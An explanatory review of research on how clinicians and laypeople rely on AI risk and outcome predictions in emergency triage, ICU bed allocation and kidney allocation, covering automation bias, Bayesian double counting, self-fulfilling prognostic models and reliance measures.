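# How clinicians and laypeople use AI predictions in medical triage and allocation

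## What triage predictions are and what reliance on them means

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit to decide whom to treat first, or whether to treat them at all. Hospitals do it whenever more people need care than the available staff, beds or organs can serve at once. Traditionally, a nurse or doctor made the judgment with the help of a written scale. Some now also have software that uses a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate or to survive a given treatment, and a person decides how to act on that estimate.

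A prediction's accuracy is separate from how well people use it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, an older language model, scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, only two points above the 74% scored by physicians who could not.

Triage and allocation decisions differ in pace and stakes. In an emergency department, a nurse assigns each new arrival an urgency level based on the patient's complaint, appearance and perhaps a set of vital signs. This happens within minutes and shapes the rest of the visit, according to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians. A physician choosing whom to admit to intensive care usually has more information, such as test results and some hours of observation, but the decision is harder. The physician must judge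 whether a patient would do better there than on an ordinary ward, and must choose between patients if two could use the last bed. Transplant teams face a lasting shortage of kidneys. Sometimes the team chooses among possible recipients, but often an organ-sharing organisation's rules have already ranked the candidates, and the team decides whether to accept a kidney for a particular patient or decline it and hope for a better one. Filling the last intensive care bed and placing a kidney are allocation decisions, meaning choices about which patient receives a scarce resource. The emergency nurse mostly decides the order of treatment, though a long enough wait harms some patients as much as a refusal would.

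### The Emergency Severity Index and its errors

Most American emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US departments use it, citing a 2019 source.

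The nurse works through four questions in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. Someone who has stopped breathing or does not respond does, and gets level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk. Patients who might get worse, are newly confused, or are in severe pain or distress get level 2. Everyone else counts as stable, and the third question is how many types of resource their visit is likely to use. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and blood tests plus a chest X-ray count as two, but tablets and crutches do not count. Last, the nurse checks vital signs and considers moving an adult to a more urgent level if their heart rate is above 100, they take more than 20 breaths a minute, or their blood oxygen is below 92%.

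Two of those questions are forecasts (will this patient deteriorate, and what will the visit require?). Triage therefore involved prediction well before any software, and an algorithm's estimate is a second opinion on something the nurse has to guess anyway. That second opinion is probably most useful in the middle of the scale. According to ACEP Now, 50 to 70% of patients are assigned to level 3, where they wait longest and their course is least certain.

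A triage level should describe the patient, not the state of the department. Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sets no target waiting times. But the Emergency Nurses Association reports that colleagues press nurses to downgrade patients when the department is crowded, and calls the practice dangerous. Downgrading is also a problem for research, because studies often use the recorded level as the human baseline, and that level may not match the nurse's own judgment.

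Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The largest count comes from *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. The researchers judged each rating by what happened after triage. They counted level 3 patients as under-triaged if they then needed a critical intervention, and level 2 or 3 patients as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource. By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

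Despite the low 3.3% figure, nurses placed only 66% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention in level 1 or 2. The patients they missed included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs but were waiting at level 4, and people in septic shock at level 3. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than white patients, so the human judgment that algorithms are compared with is not neutral either.

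The two errors harm different people. Under-triage delays treatment for a sick patient, who may die as a result. Over-triage fills beds, takes up staff time with unnecessary tests, and makes everyone else wait longer, possibly including someone sicker. Sax and colleagues note that efforts to reduce one error may increase the other. Their data cannot show how many over-triaged patients it is worth accepting to catch one more stroke, because they did not measure patients' outcomes. They also judged whether a rating was correct using events that came after it. Some patients deteriorate in ways that no nurse could have foreseen, and a high rating may itself prompt a physician to order more tests, which then make the rating look correct.

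### What the software shows, and to whom

A risk prediction is an estimated probability that a patient will deteriorate or need urgent care, such as "18% chance of needing intensive care within 24 hours". An outcome prediction is an estimated probability of a later result, usually under a stated treatment, such as "85% chance that this kidney will still be working in five years if this patient receives it". (Both percentages are invented.) A recommendation names an action, such as "assign ESI level 2". Decision support is software that shows any of these to a clinician and leaves the decision to them.

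Risk predictions, outcome predictions and recommendations leave different decisions to the reader. Someone who sees an 18% risk still has to decide whether that is high enough to move the patient ahead of others. With a recommendation, the developer has already set that threshold, and the nurse cannot see how it balances under-triage against over-triage. Risk and outcome predictions can also favor different patients, because the patient most likely to die without a bed is not always the one most likely to survive with it.

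AI predictions reach the public, dispatchers and nurses as well as doctors. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Chenais, Lagarde and Gil-Jardiné, 2023) describes software used at most stages of a patient's route to hospital. Members of the public type their symptoms into symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that advise whether and where to seek care. Emergency dispatchers can use Corti, a system that analyses the caller's speech and flags a likely cardiac arrest. Triage nurses in 16 US hospitals had access to KATE, a triage tool whose validation study put its accuracy 27% above that of the average nurse, though as of 2023 nobody had published a study of its effect in use. Physicians see predictions later, when they decide on admission, intensive care or a transplant, and may pass them on to the patient.

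A nurse can check an estimate against the patient in front of them, but someone at home with chest pain has much less to check it against. If a falsely reassuring answer keeps that person at home, no clinician gets the chance to correct it.

### Reliance, good and bad

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. For numerical estimates, researchers often express it as weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not better in itself. A nurse who accepts every suggestion from a system that is right nine times in ten will do well on average but will also accept all its mistakes.

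That definition fits recommendations better than probabilities. If the software put a patient's risk of deteriorating at 10% and the patient deteriorated, that alone does not make the prediction wrong, because one in ten such patients would be expected to deteriorate. The accuracy of the probabilities can be judged only over many cases.

People can rely on predictions too little or too much. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. A single rejection does not establish it, since the clinician may have noticed something missing from the record, such as the colour of the patient's face. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, despite contrary evidence. It takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a nurse accepts the software's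 level 4 rating although the patient is grey and sweating. In an omission error, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when the deterioration alarm stays off and nobody on the ward looks closely at a patient who is getting worse.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Automation bias*, a study from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They traced the resulting errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilots read the message and did not check the instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots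 shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. The magazine adds that self-doubt may have contributed as much as trust in the automation, because a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer detected something he missed.

Pilots also miss things without computers, so these trials alone could not show that automation caused the errors. Skitka made the comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a false instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although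 they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. These students also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. This is a good reason to measure what people do rather than what they say about trust.

Although the aid introduced new errors, it still helped overall. Students who had it answered about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

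Working in pairs did not reduce omission or commission errors when Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 students working alone. Telling students to verify every instruction did not help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the display. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the numbers should not be applied to hospitals. But having a clinician check a prediction is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the aid discourages checking.

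Studies of automation bias in medicine came later. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, noted that most research found better overall performance with decision support, and that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could bring. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error with and without alerts. They had 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribe for simulated patients, with one dangerous prescription in each case. Students missed it 49% of the time with no alerts and 8% of the time with correct alerts. When the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous drug 78% of the time. They also withheld the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% with no alerts. The students knew that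 the alerts were occasionally wrong and could check a drug reference with one click.

This evidence doesn't clearly show whether a failure to warn or a false alarm misleads people more. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which would make under-triage the greater concern. In the prescribing experiment, false alarms increased errors more than failures to warn did, but students without alerts already missed half of the dangerous prescriptions, so failures to warn had less room to increase errors. The faulty software also made both mistakes in the same case, and a student dealing with a false alarm may have felt that the checking was done.

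### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can use theory to work out what an ideal decision-maker would do with a prediction, which gives a standard but doesn't show how people behave. Experiments mostly use vignettes, which are written or simulated patient cases. Researchers can change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and use random assignment to establish what caused any difference in response. For instance, they can attribute identical advice to an AI or to a doctor, and any difference in response is the label effect. But the cases are artificial, so wrong answers harm no patients, and bad advice may be far more common than in a working system. Studies of working systems involve real patients and queues, but a hospital that installs new software may change its staffing or training in the same months. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous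 growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics took up AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, or something else may have changed in between, so Sánchez classes the drop as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. A randomised trial inside a working hospital avoids much of this difficulty, but Chenais and colleagues found in 2023 that most AI research in emergency medicine was retrospective and had not gone beyond proof of concept.

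## What a decision-maker should do with a prediction, and how reliance is measured

In theory, an ideal decision-maker combines a prediction with everything else they know, then chooses the action with the lowest expected harm. Nurses don't do this calculation at the bedside, but researchers need it to judge whether a nurse who raised their estimate of a patient's risk from 25% to 40% after seeing the software's estimate changed it too much or too little.

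### Combining the clinician's evidence with the AI's

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply using odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one patient deteriorates for every nine who do not. New evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more common the evidence is among patients who deteriorate than among those who don't.

Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain complaint deteriorate, which is odds of 1 to 9. A clinician examines a patient with this complaint and finds signs that are three times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't. The odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The software's result is four times as common among patients who deteriorate. If its evidence is independent of hers, she multiplies again and gets 12 to 9, or 57%. Independent means that, among patients with the same eventual outcome, her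 signs don't help to predict the software's result. This might be roughly true if she went by the patient's appearance and the software went by old records.

Now suppose the software's inputs include everything she saw, which was the pulse and breathing rate on the monitor. Its factor of 4 then already contains her factor of 3, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, or 31%, and she should move only from 25% to 31%. If she multiplies by both factors, she counts the same readings twice and ends up at 57%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), which sets out this benchmark for an experiment with radiologists, calls this double counting "signal dependence neglect".

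Starting from the 10% base rate, the software's evidence alone gives 31%, so the screen shows 31% whether or not that evidence overlaps with hers. She has to know what went into the figure to tell whether it is the final answer or should be combined with her own evidence to give 57%. Averaging her 25% with the software's 31% gives 28%, which is too low in both cases.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between full overlap and none. The general rule is:

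final odds = base-rate odds × clinician's factor × AI's factor given what the clinician already knows

With full overlap the last factor is only 4/3, because that is all the AI adds.

People can also give the AI's evidence the wrong weight. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a person's only mistake is to give it too little, the AI still improves their decisions. Double counting, however, can make some decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. The two mistakes can partly cancel. A clinician who double counts but gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale multiplies her odds by 2 instead of 4. She ends at 40%, which is still too high but closer to the correct 31% than the 57% she would reach by double counting alone.

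When a condition is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women flags 8 women with cancer and 99 without it. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result therefore have cancer. Many people, including physicians, mistake the 80% detection rate for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is a form of base rate neglect. An AI alert for a rare emergency can be misread in the same way.

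### From a probability to an action

How high a probability must be to justify acting depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Acting is the better choice when

p / (1 − p) > harm of acting needlessly / harm of failing to act

where p is the probability that the patient needs urgent care. If failing to act is one and a half times as bad as acting needlessly, the odds must exceed 2 to 3, which is a threshold of 40%. At 57% the clinician should move the patient ahead of others, and at 31% she should not. So in the example with full overlap, double counting reverses the decision and someone else waits longer because of it.

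Double counting changes the action only when the threshold lies between the right probability and the wrong one. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and both 31% and 57% are well above it, so the action would be the same. The threshold also matters for judging human triage. The Californian nurses in the study by Sax and colleagues over-triaged almost nine patients for every one they under-triaged, and this may reflect a low threshold more than poor judgment.

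### Why a survival prediction does not settle who gets the bed

Suppose one intensive care bed is free and two patients need it. Patient A has an 80% chance of surviving if treated there and a 70% chance if not. Patient B's chances are 50% and 10%. Ranking the patients by prognosis, here their predicted survival with treatment, puts A first. B would rank first by benefit, because the bed adds 40 percentage points to B's chances and only 10 to A's. The expected number of survivors is 1.2 (0.7 plus 0.5) if B gets the bed, compared with 0.9 (0.8 plus 0.1) if A does.

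Ranking by urgency would also have put B first, since B is more likely to die without the bed, but urgency and benefit just happen to agree in this example. A third patient with a 3% chance of surviving in intensive care and a 1% chance outside it would be the most urgent but would gain only 2 percentage points from the bed.

Saving the most lives is one defensible aim, but a hospital might also consider the years of life at stake or how long someone has waited. Any rule based on how much a bed would help each patient requires estimates of the patient's outcome with and without the bed, and a survival prediction provides only one of these.

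It may be unclear whether a predicted chance of survival assumes that the patient will be treated. Developers usually train outcome models on past records, in which some patients got the treatment and others did not. Suppose a hospital treated half of a group of similar patients, chosen without regard to their condition, and 30% of the whole group survived. A model trained on those records would predict a 30% chance for a similar patient. If treatment affects survival, that is neither the patient's chance with treatment nor the chance without it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) recommends models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, or that estimate the difference the treatment makes. These are harder to build because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. The missing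 number has to come from a randomised trial or from assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

Doctors also use predictions in opposite ways. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack because their outlook is poor, but in a pandemic may reserve ventilators for patients whose outlook is good.

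### Predictions that make themselves come true

When patients are treated only if their outlook is good, a prediction can cause the outcome it forecasts. A patient who is predicted to die gets no treatment and dies, which makes the model look accurate.

Patients A and B show how large the effect can be. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients like each of them and treats everyone, so that 80 of the first group and 50 of the second survive. It then adopts a model that correctly predicts these rates, and stops treating anyone with a predicted survival of 50% or less. Now 80 of the first group and only 10 of the second survive, so 40 more patients die. A standard measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC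 rises from 0.66 before the change to 0.85 after it, so the model appears much more accurate even though its use led to more deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example that is also hypothetical but closer to practice. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for the patients likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from patients it would help and gives it to patients it does not help. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates them well.

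The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and doctors follow a fixed cut-off. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook and the treatment helps every group, the AUC cannot fall. This policy harms some patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, because they lose an effective treatment. If the hospital used to treat no one, the policy benefits the patients who are now treated, with the same rise in AUC.

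A useful warning system can seem inaccurate because people act on its warnings. Suppose software flags patients as having a 40% risk of septic shock, nurses give them antibiotics early, and only 15% go into shock. The predictions look much too high, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

A calibration check tests whether, for example, about half the patients with a predicted 50% chance of survival do survive. It would have exposed the problem with patients like B, only 10% of whom survived. But a change that helps patients also upsets calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to patients. Either no treatment decisions changed, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

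They therefore want hospitals to track patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy, and they criticise American and European regulators' monitoring plans for focusing on accuracy. They think the best test is a trial that gives some randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without access.

Doctors using decision support do not follow a fixed cut-off. If the doctors in the invented hospital had overridden the model for half of the patients like B, 30 of the 100 would have survived instead of 10. How much good or harm a prediction does depends on how often people follow it, and in which cases.

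### Measuring how far people follow advice

The formula for weight on advice is:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first puts a patient's risk at 60%, sees advice of 30% and settles on 50%, they have moved 10 of a possible 30 points, so the weight given to the advice is 0.33. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to measure AI's effect on decisions, has the formula with absolute values. In that form, a person who moved away from the advice, from 60% to 70%, would also score 0.33, so keeping the sign is safer.

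Weight on advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. It also does not measure whether revising the estimate was right. An ideal reasoner can score far above 1. The clinician who starts at 25%, sees 31% and correctly concludes 57% has a weight on advice of more than 5, and a researcher who treated 1 as the maximum would record her correct answer as an error.

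Weight on advice is of little use for choices such as "urgent or not", where a person either changes their answer or keeps it. For these choices, researchers often report a switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Some papers divide by all cases instead. If someone disagrees with the AI in 20 out of 100 cases and switches in 5, the switching rate is 25% by the first method and 5% by the second.

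Whether a person should switch to the AI's answer depends on which of them was right, so Von Felten and colleagues follow earlier work in using two rates. The first is how often people switched to the correct answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Fully appropriate reliance would mean scoring 100% on both. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or already held the same opinion.

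An invented example shows why both rates are needed. Two nurses each judge whether 100 patients need urgent care, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI is right about 80 patients, and each nurse is initially right about 75. Each nurse's first judgment matches the AI's for 75 patients and is correct for 65 of them. In the 25 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 15 and the nurse in 10.

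| | Nurse X | Nurse Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 87% | 87% |
| Switched after disagreeing | 12 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Followed the AI when it was right and the nurse was wrong | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 87% |

Agreement and switching are identical, yet Nurse X gained nothing from the AI and Nurse Y gained 12 points.

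All these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice. In a working hospital, the estimate may be on the screen from the start, and people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. Experiments that collect first answers could therefore understate reliance in practice.

### Why agreement alone misleads

Campagner and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They analysed four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then answered again. The paper reports about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, although the four samples it describes add up to 314. The researchers simulated the AI in three of the experiments, setting its accuracy at 70 or 80%, and used a working model in the fourth, which involved X-rays.

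In the MRI experiment, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans, and their final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time. In the X-ray experiment, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 images, and their final answers matched the AI's 72% of the time. By this measure, the two groups relied on AI about equally, but the radiologists changed their answer in only 6% of cases, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists. Agreement with the AI, corrected for chance, rose by 0.27 after clinicians saw its advice in the X-ray experiment but did not rise in the MRI experiment.

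Most of the 71% agreement between the radiologists and the AI was there before the radiologists saw any advice. On their own, the radiologists were right 79% of the time and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two judges that accurate, making their mistakes independently, would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions without communicating.

High agreement with an AI can also include many shared mistakes. In the third experiment, 21 medical professionals at an Italian university hospital read heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's in 79% of cases, and 27% of those matching answers were wrong. For the X-rays, the figure was 4%.

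The radiologists usually kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. This pattern, called self-anchoring bias, kept the AI's benefit close to zero. Wrong advice also hardly ever misled them. A single number for "trust in AI" would not have shown either pattern.

The results for individual specialties are less certain than this contrast. Seven orthopaedists judging 12 images made only 84 decisions. The pooled results mostly reflect the fourth experiment, on endoscopy videos, which supplied about 12,000 decisions. The paper's composite score for appropriate reliance also has a flaw. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the score counts the case as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rises, so an expert who was already certain and correct lowers it. This may partly explain why the X-ray experiment did worse than chance on a related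 measure even though AI advice halved the odds of an error.

### Whether the team beats its better member

A practical test of appropriate reliance is whether the clinician and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. If a hospital could use any of the three, accuracy would justify the combination only if it passed this test. In the invented example, Nurse Y passes, with 87% accuracy using the AI, against 80% for the AI alone and 75% for the nurse alone. Nurse X fails, as did the physicians in the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, who scored lower with the model's help than the model did alone.

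*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in triage, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.27.

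People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment in which people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI managed 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same set-up, with an AI that was also 73% accurate, people were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination reached 69%. If triage software is more accurate than the average nurse, as KATE's validation study reported, these results suggest that nurses using it would improve but still do worse than the software alone. However, the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one hospital.

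Most of that evidence predates modern language models. *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint by the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), describes a newer meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern is much the same, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out experiments with outlying results shrinks the loss to 0.20. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors in the data may remain.

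*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found 67 studies of diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can show whether AI helped clinicians, but not whether clinicians added anything to the AI. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that doctors working with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

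Failing the test does not always mean that the AI should decide alone. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, what matters is whether clinicians do better with the AI than without it, and on average they do. The result also depends on how performance is measured. A combination that makes more errors overall may still be preferable if it misses fewer emergencies.

The experiments may also have been unfair to people, because most gave them little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. Where participants got this feedback, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12. In the other papers, they fell short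 of it by 0.17. Neither figure clearly differs from zero, and no experiment varied feedback at random, so other differences between the papers could explain the gap.

Feedback like this would be hard to provide in triage and allocation. A triage nurse may never hear what happened to the patient. A doctor who refuses patient B the bed because B is predicted to do poorly will usually see B die, and will then trust the prediction more.

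## Experiments on how laypeople allocate kidneys when a prediction is shown

Some researchers want the public's values to shape the rules for allocating organs and the software that applies them. To learn those values, they usually show laypeople pairs of invented patients and ask who should get the kidney. Showing each patient's predicted chance of survival may change people's answers, and not only because they favor the patient with the better chance.

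### Survival chances with no algorithm involved

Laypeople care about patients' chances of survival even when nobody mentions an algorithm. For *Who should get the scarce ICU bed?* (2022), Cardenas, Carson and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans in August and September 2020. Each respondent chose four times which of three COVID-19 patients should get the last intensive care bed. The patients differed in age, gender, chance of surviving with the bed, and whether they had a disability, such as Alzheimer's disease, that left them unable to care for themselves.

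The chance of survival had the largest effect. Suppose two patients differ only in their chance of surviving with the bed, which is 80% for one and 20% for the other. The researchers' statistical model predicts that people would choose the patient with the 80% chance about 74% of the time. Cardenas and colleagues conclude that doctors could simply give the bed to whoever is most likely to survive. The public's average preference is consistent with this, but about a quarter of choices in this example would still go to the patient with the much lower chance. Some of those choices may reflect other values, and some may reflect inattention.

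Respondents also learned that all three patients were almost certain to die without the bed, so a patient's chance of surviving with it was roughly equal to the benefit of getting it. The results therefore don't show whether respondents wanted to help the patient with the best prognosis or the one who would gain the most.

In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) let people name their own criteria. In June 2020 they asked 525 UK residents what doctors should consider when there are too few ventilators, and what it would be wrong to consider. Participants most often said doctors should consider age (81%), general health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%). They most often said it would be wrong to consider race (56%), and 19% said the same of age. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably brought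 it to mind.

A separate group of 505 people then judged whether each of 30 features should count for or against a patient. The three that counted most against a patient were a low chance of survival, past violent crime and needless exposure to infection. But a chance of dying soon was among the three that counted most in a patient's favor. A very sick patient could fit both descriptions, so a prediction may help or hurt that patient depending on whether people see the risk of dying without treatment or the chance of surviving with it.

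British participants may have used age partly as a stand-in for prognosis. Of the reasons they gave for why age mattered, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. In the American survey, where respondents could see each patient's chance of survival, age made almost no difference on average. This is consistent with people using age to guess at survival only when they have no estimate, but the evidence is weak because the surveys asked different questions in different countries. The American average also combines opposing preferences. Respondents under 30 were less likely to choose patients aged 40 to 60, while respondents over 50 preferred middle-aged patients to the young and the old.

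### Adding a prediction to the choice

An experiment can test this better by showing people the same kinds of patients with and without a prediction. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw 29 pairs of patients who needed a kidney and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only one available.

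The researchers chose four facts about each patient to represent four ethical principles for sharing scarce treatments:

| Fact about the patient | Possible values | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Past kidney donation | Donated or not | Rewarding social usefulness |
| Waiting time | Less than 1 year to 5 years | Treating people equally |
| Kidney disease | Stage 4 (severe damage) or stage 5 (failure or near-failure) | Favoring the worst-off |
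| Chance of being alive five years after the transplant | 72% to 98% | Maximizing total benefit |

The researchers call donation, waiting time and disease stage verifiable information, because these describe the patient as they are now. The survival chance is an outcome prediction. They randomly assigned workers to see either the verifiable facts alone or all four facts, and did not explain where the prediction came from. The prediction assumed that the patient received a transplant, so workers could use it to rank patients by prognosis but not by how much they would benefit from one.

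Narayanan and colleagues hypothesized that if both patients had the same predicted survival, people would choose as they did with no prediction. They also hypothesized that unequal predictions would strengthen people's preferences when the predictions favored the patient people already preferred, and weaken those preferences when the predictions favored the other patient.

The hypothesis is that showing equal predictions for two patients will not change which one a worker prefers. For example, a worker might give a patient one point for each year of waiting and three points for stage 5 disease. Patient C, who has stage 5 disease and has waited one year, gets four points. Patient D, who has stage 4 disease and has waited three years, gets three. If both patients have a 90% chance of survival, both scores rise by the same amount and C's is still one point higher. The worker's preference can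 change only if the worker starts to value waiting or disease stage differently.

Even when the two patients' predictions were equal, workers who saw them weighed the verifiable facts differently from workers who saw no prediction. The researchers had assigned workers to the two groups at random, so showing the predictions probably caused the difference. The results for unequal predictions were closer to what the researchers had expected. Workers' existing preferences became stronger when the prediction agreed with them, and both the direction and the size of the gap between the two patients' predictions mattered.

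This is a problem for anyone who wants to build public values into allocation software. Suppose a transplant organisation surveys the public using only waiting time, disease stage and past donation, then programs the answers in as fixed weights. The same people might have wanted different weights if they had also seen survival predictions. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that whoever runs such a survey could choose what to show people to get the answers they want.

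### Why equal predictions might change the choice

People may treat the prediction as a summary of the other facts. Someone might hesitate to give a kidney to a patient with stage 5 disease because they expect the patient to do badly after surgery. If the predicted chance of survival is 90% for both this patient and a less sick one, that reason disappears, and disease stage matters only as a sign of need. This adjustment is sensible, because the prediction already accounts for the sicker patient's outlook and marking them down for it again would be double counting.

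Giving a fact less weight when a prediction is shown makes sense only if people were using that fact to guess at survival. Someone who favors a past donor probably thinks the donor has earned a kidney, and a survival prediction does not measure that. People are making a mistake if they give past donation less weight because they assume the prediction already includes it. In the paper's other experiment, people discounted the verifiable facts more when the prediction came from an AI than when it came from a doctor. The researchers take this as a possible sign that people see AI predictions as summaries.

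Another explanation is that the extra row reminds people to think about survival. A worker who had been thinking mainly about fairness might then care less about who has waited longest, even though the prediction does not favor either patient.

A 2020 experiment shifted people's choices without giving them any new information about the patients. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their moral views, falsely presented as the work of an AI. People who read that they would care more about life expectancy then favored patients with a higher life expectancy when they allocated kidneys. The assessment may have drawn their attention to life expectancy. But it also described what kind of person they were, and they may have tried to live up to that description, which they would have no reason to do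 if they had only seen a survival figure in a table.

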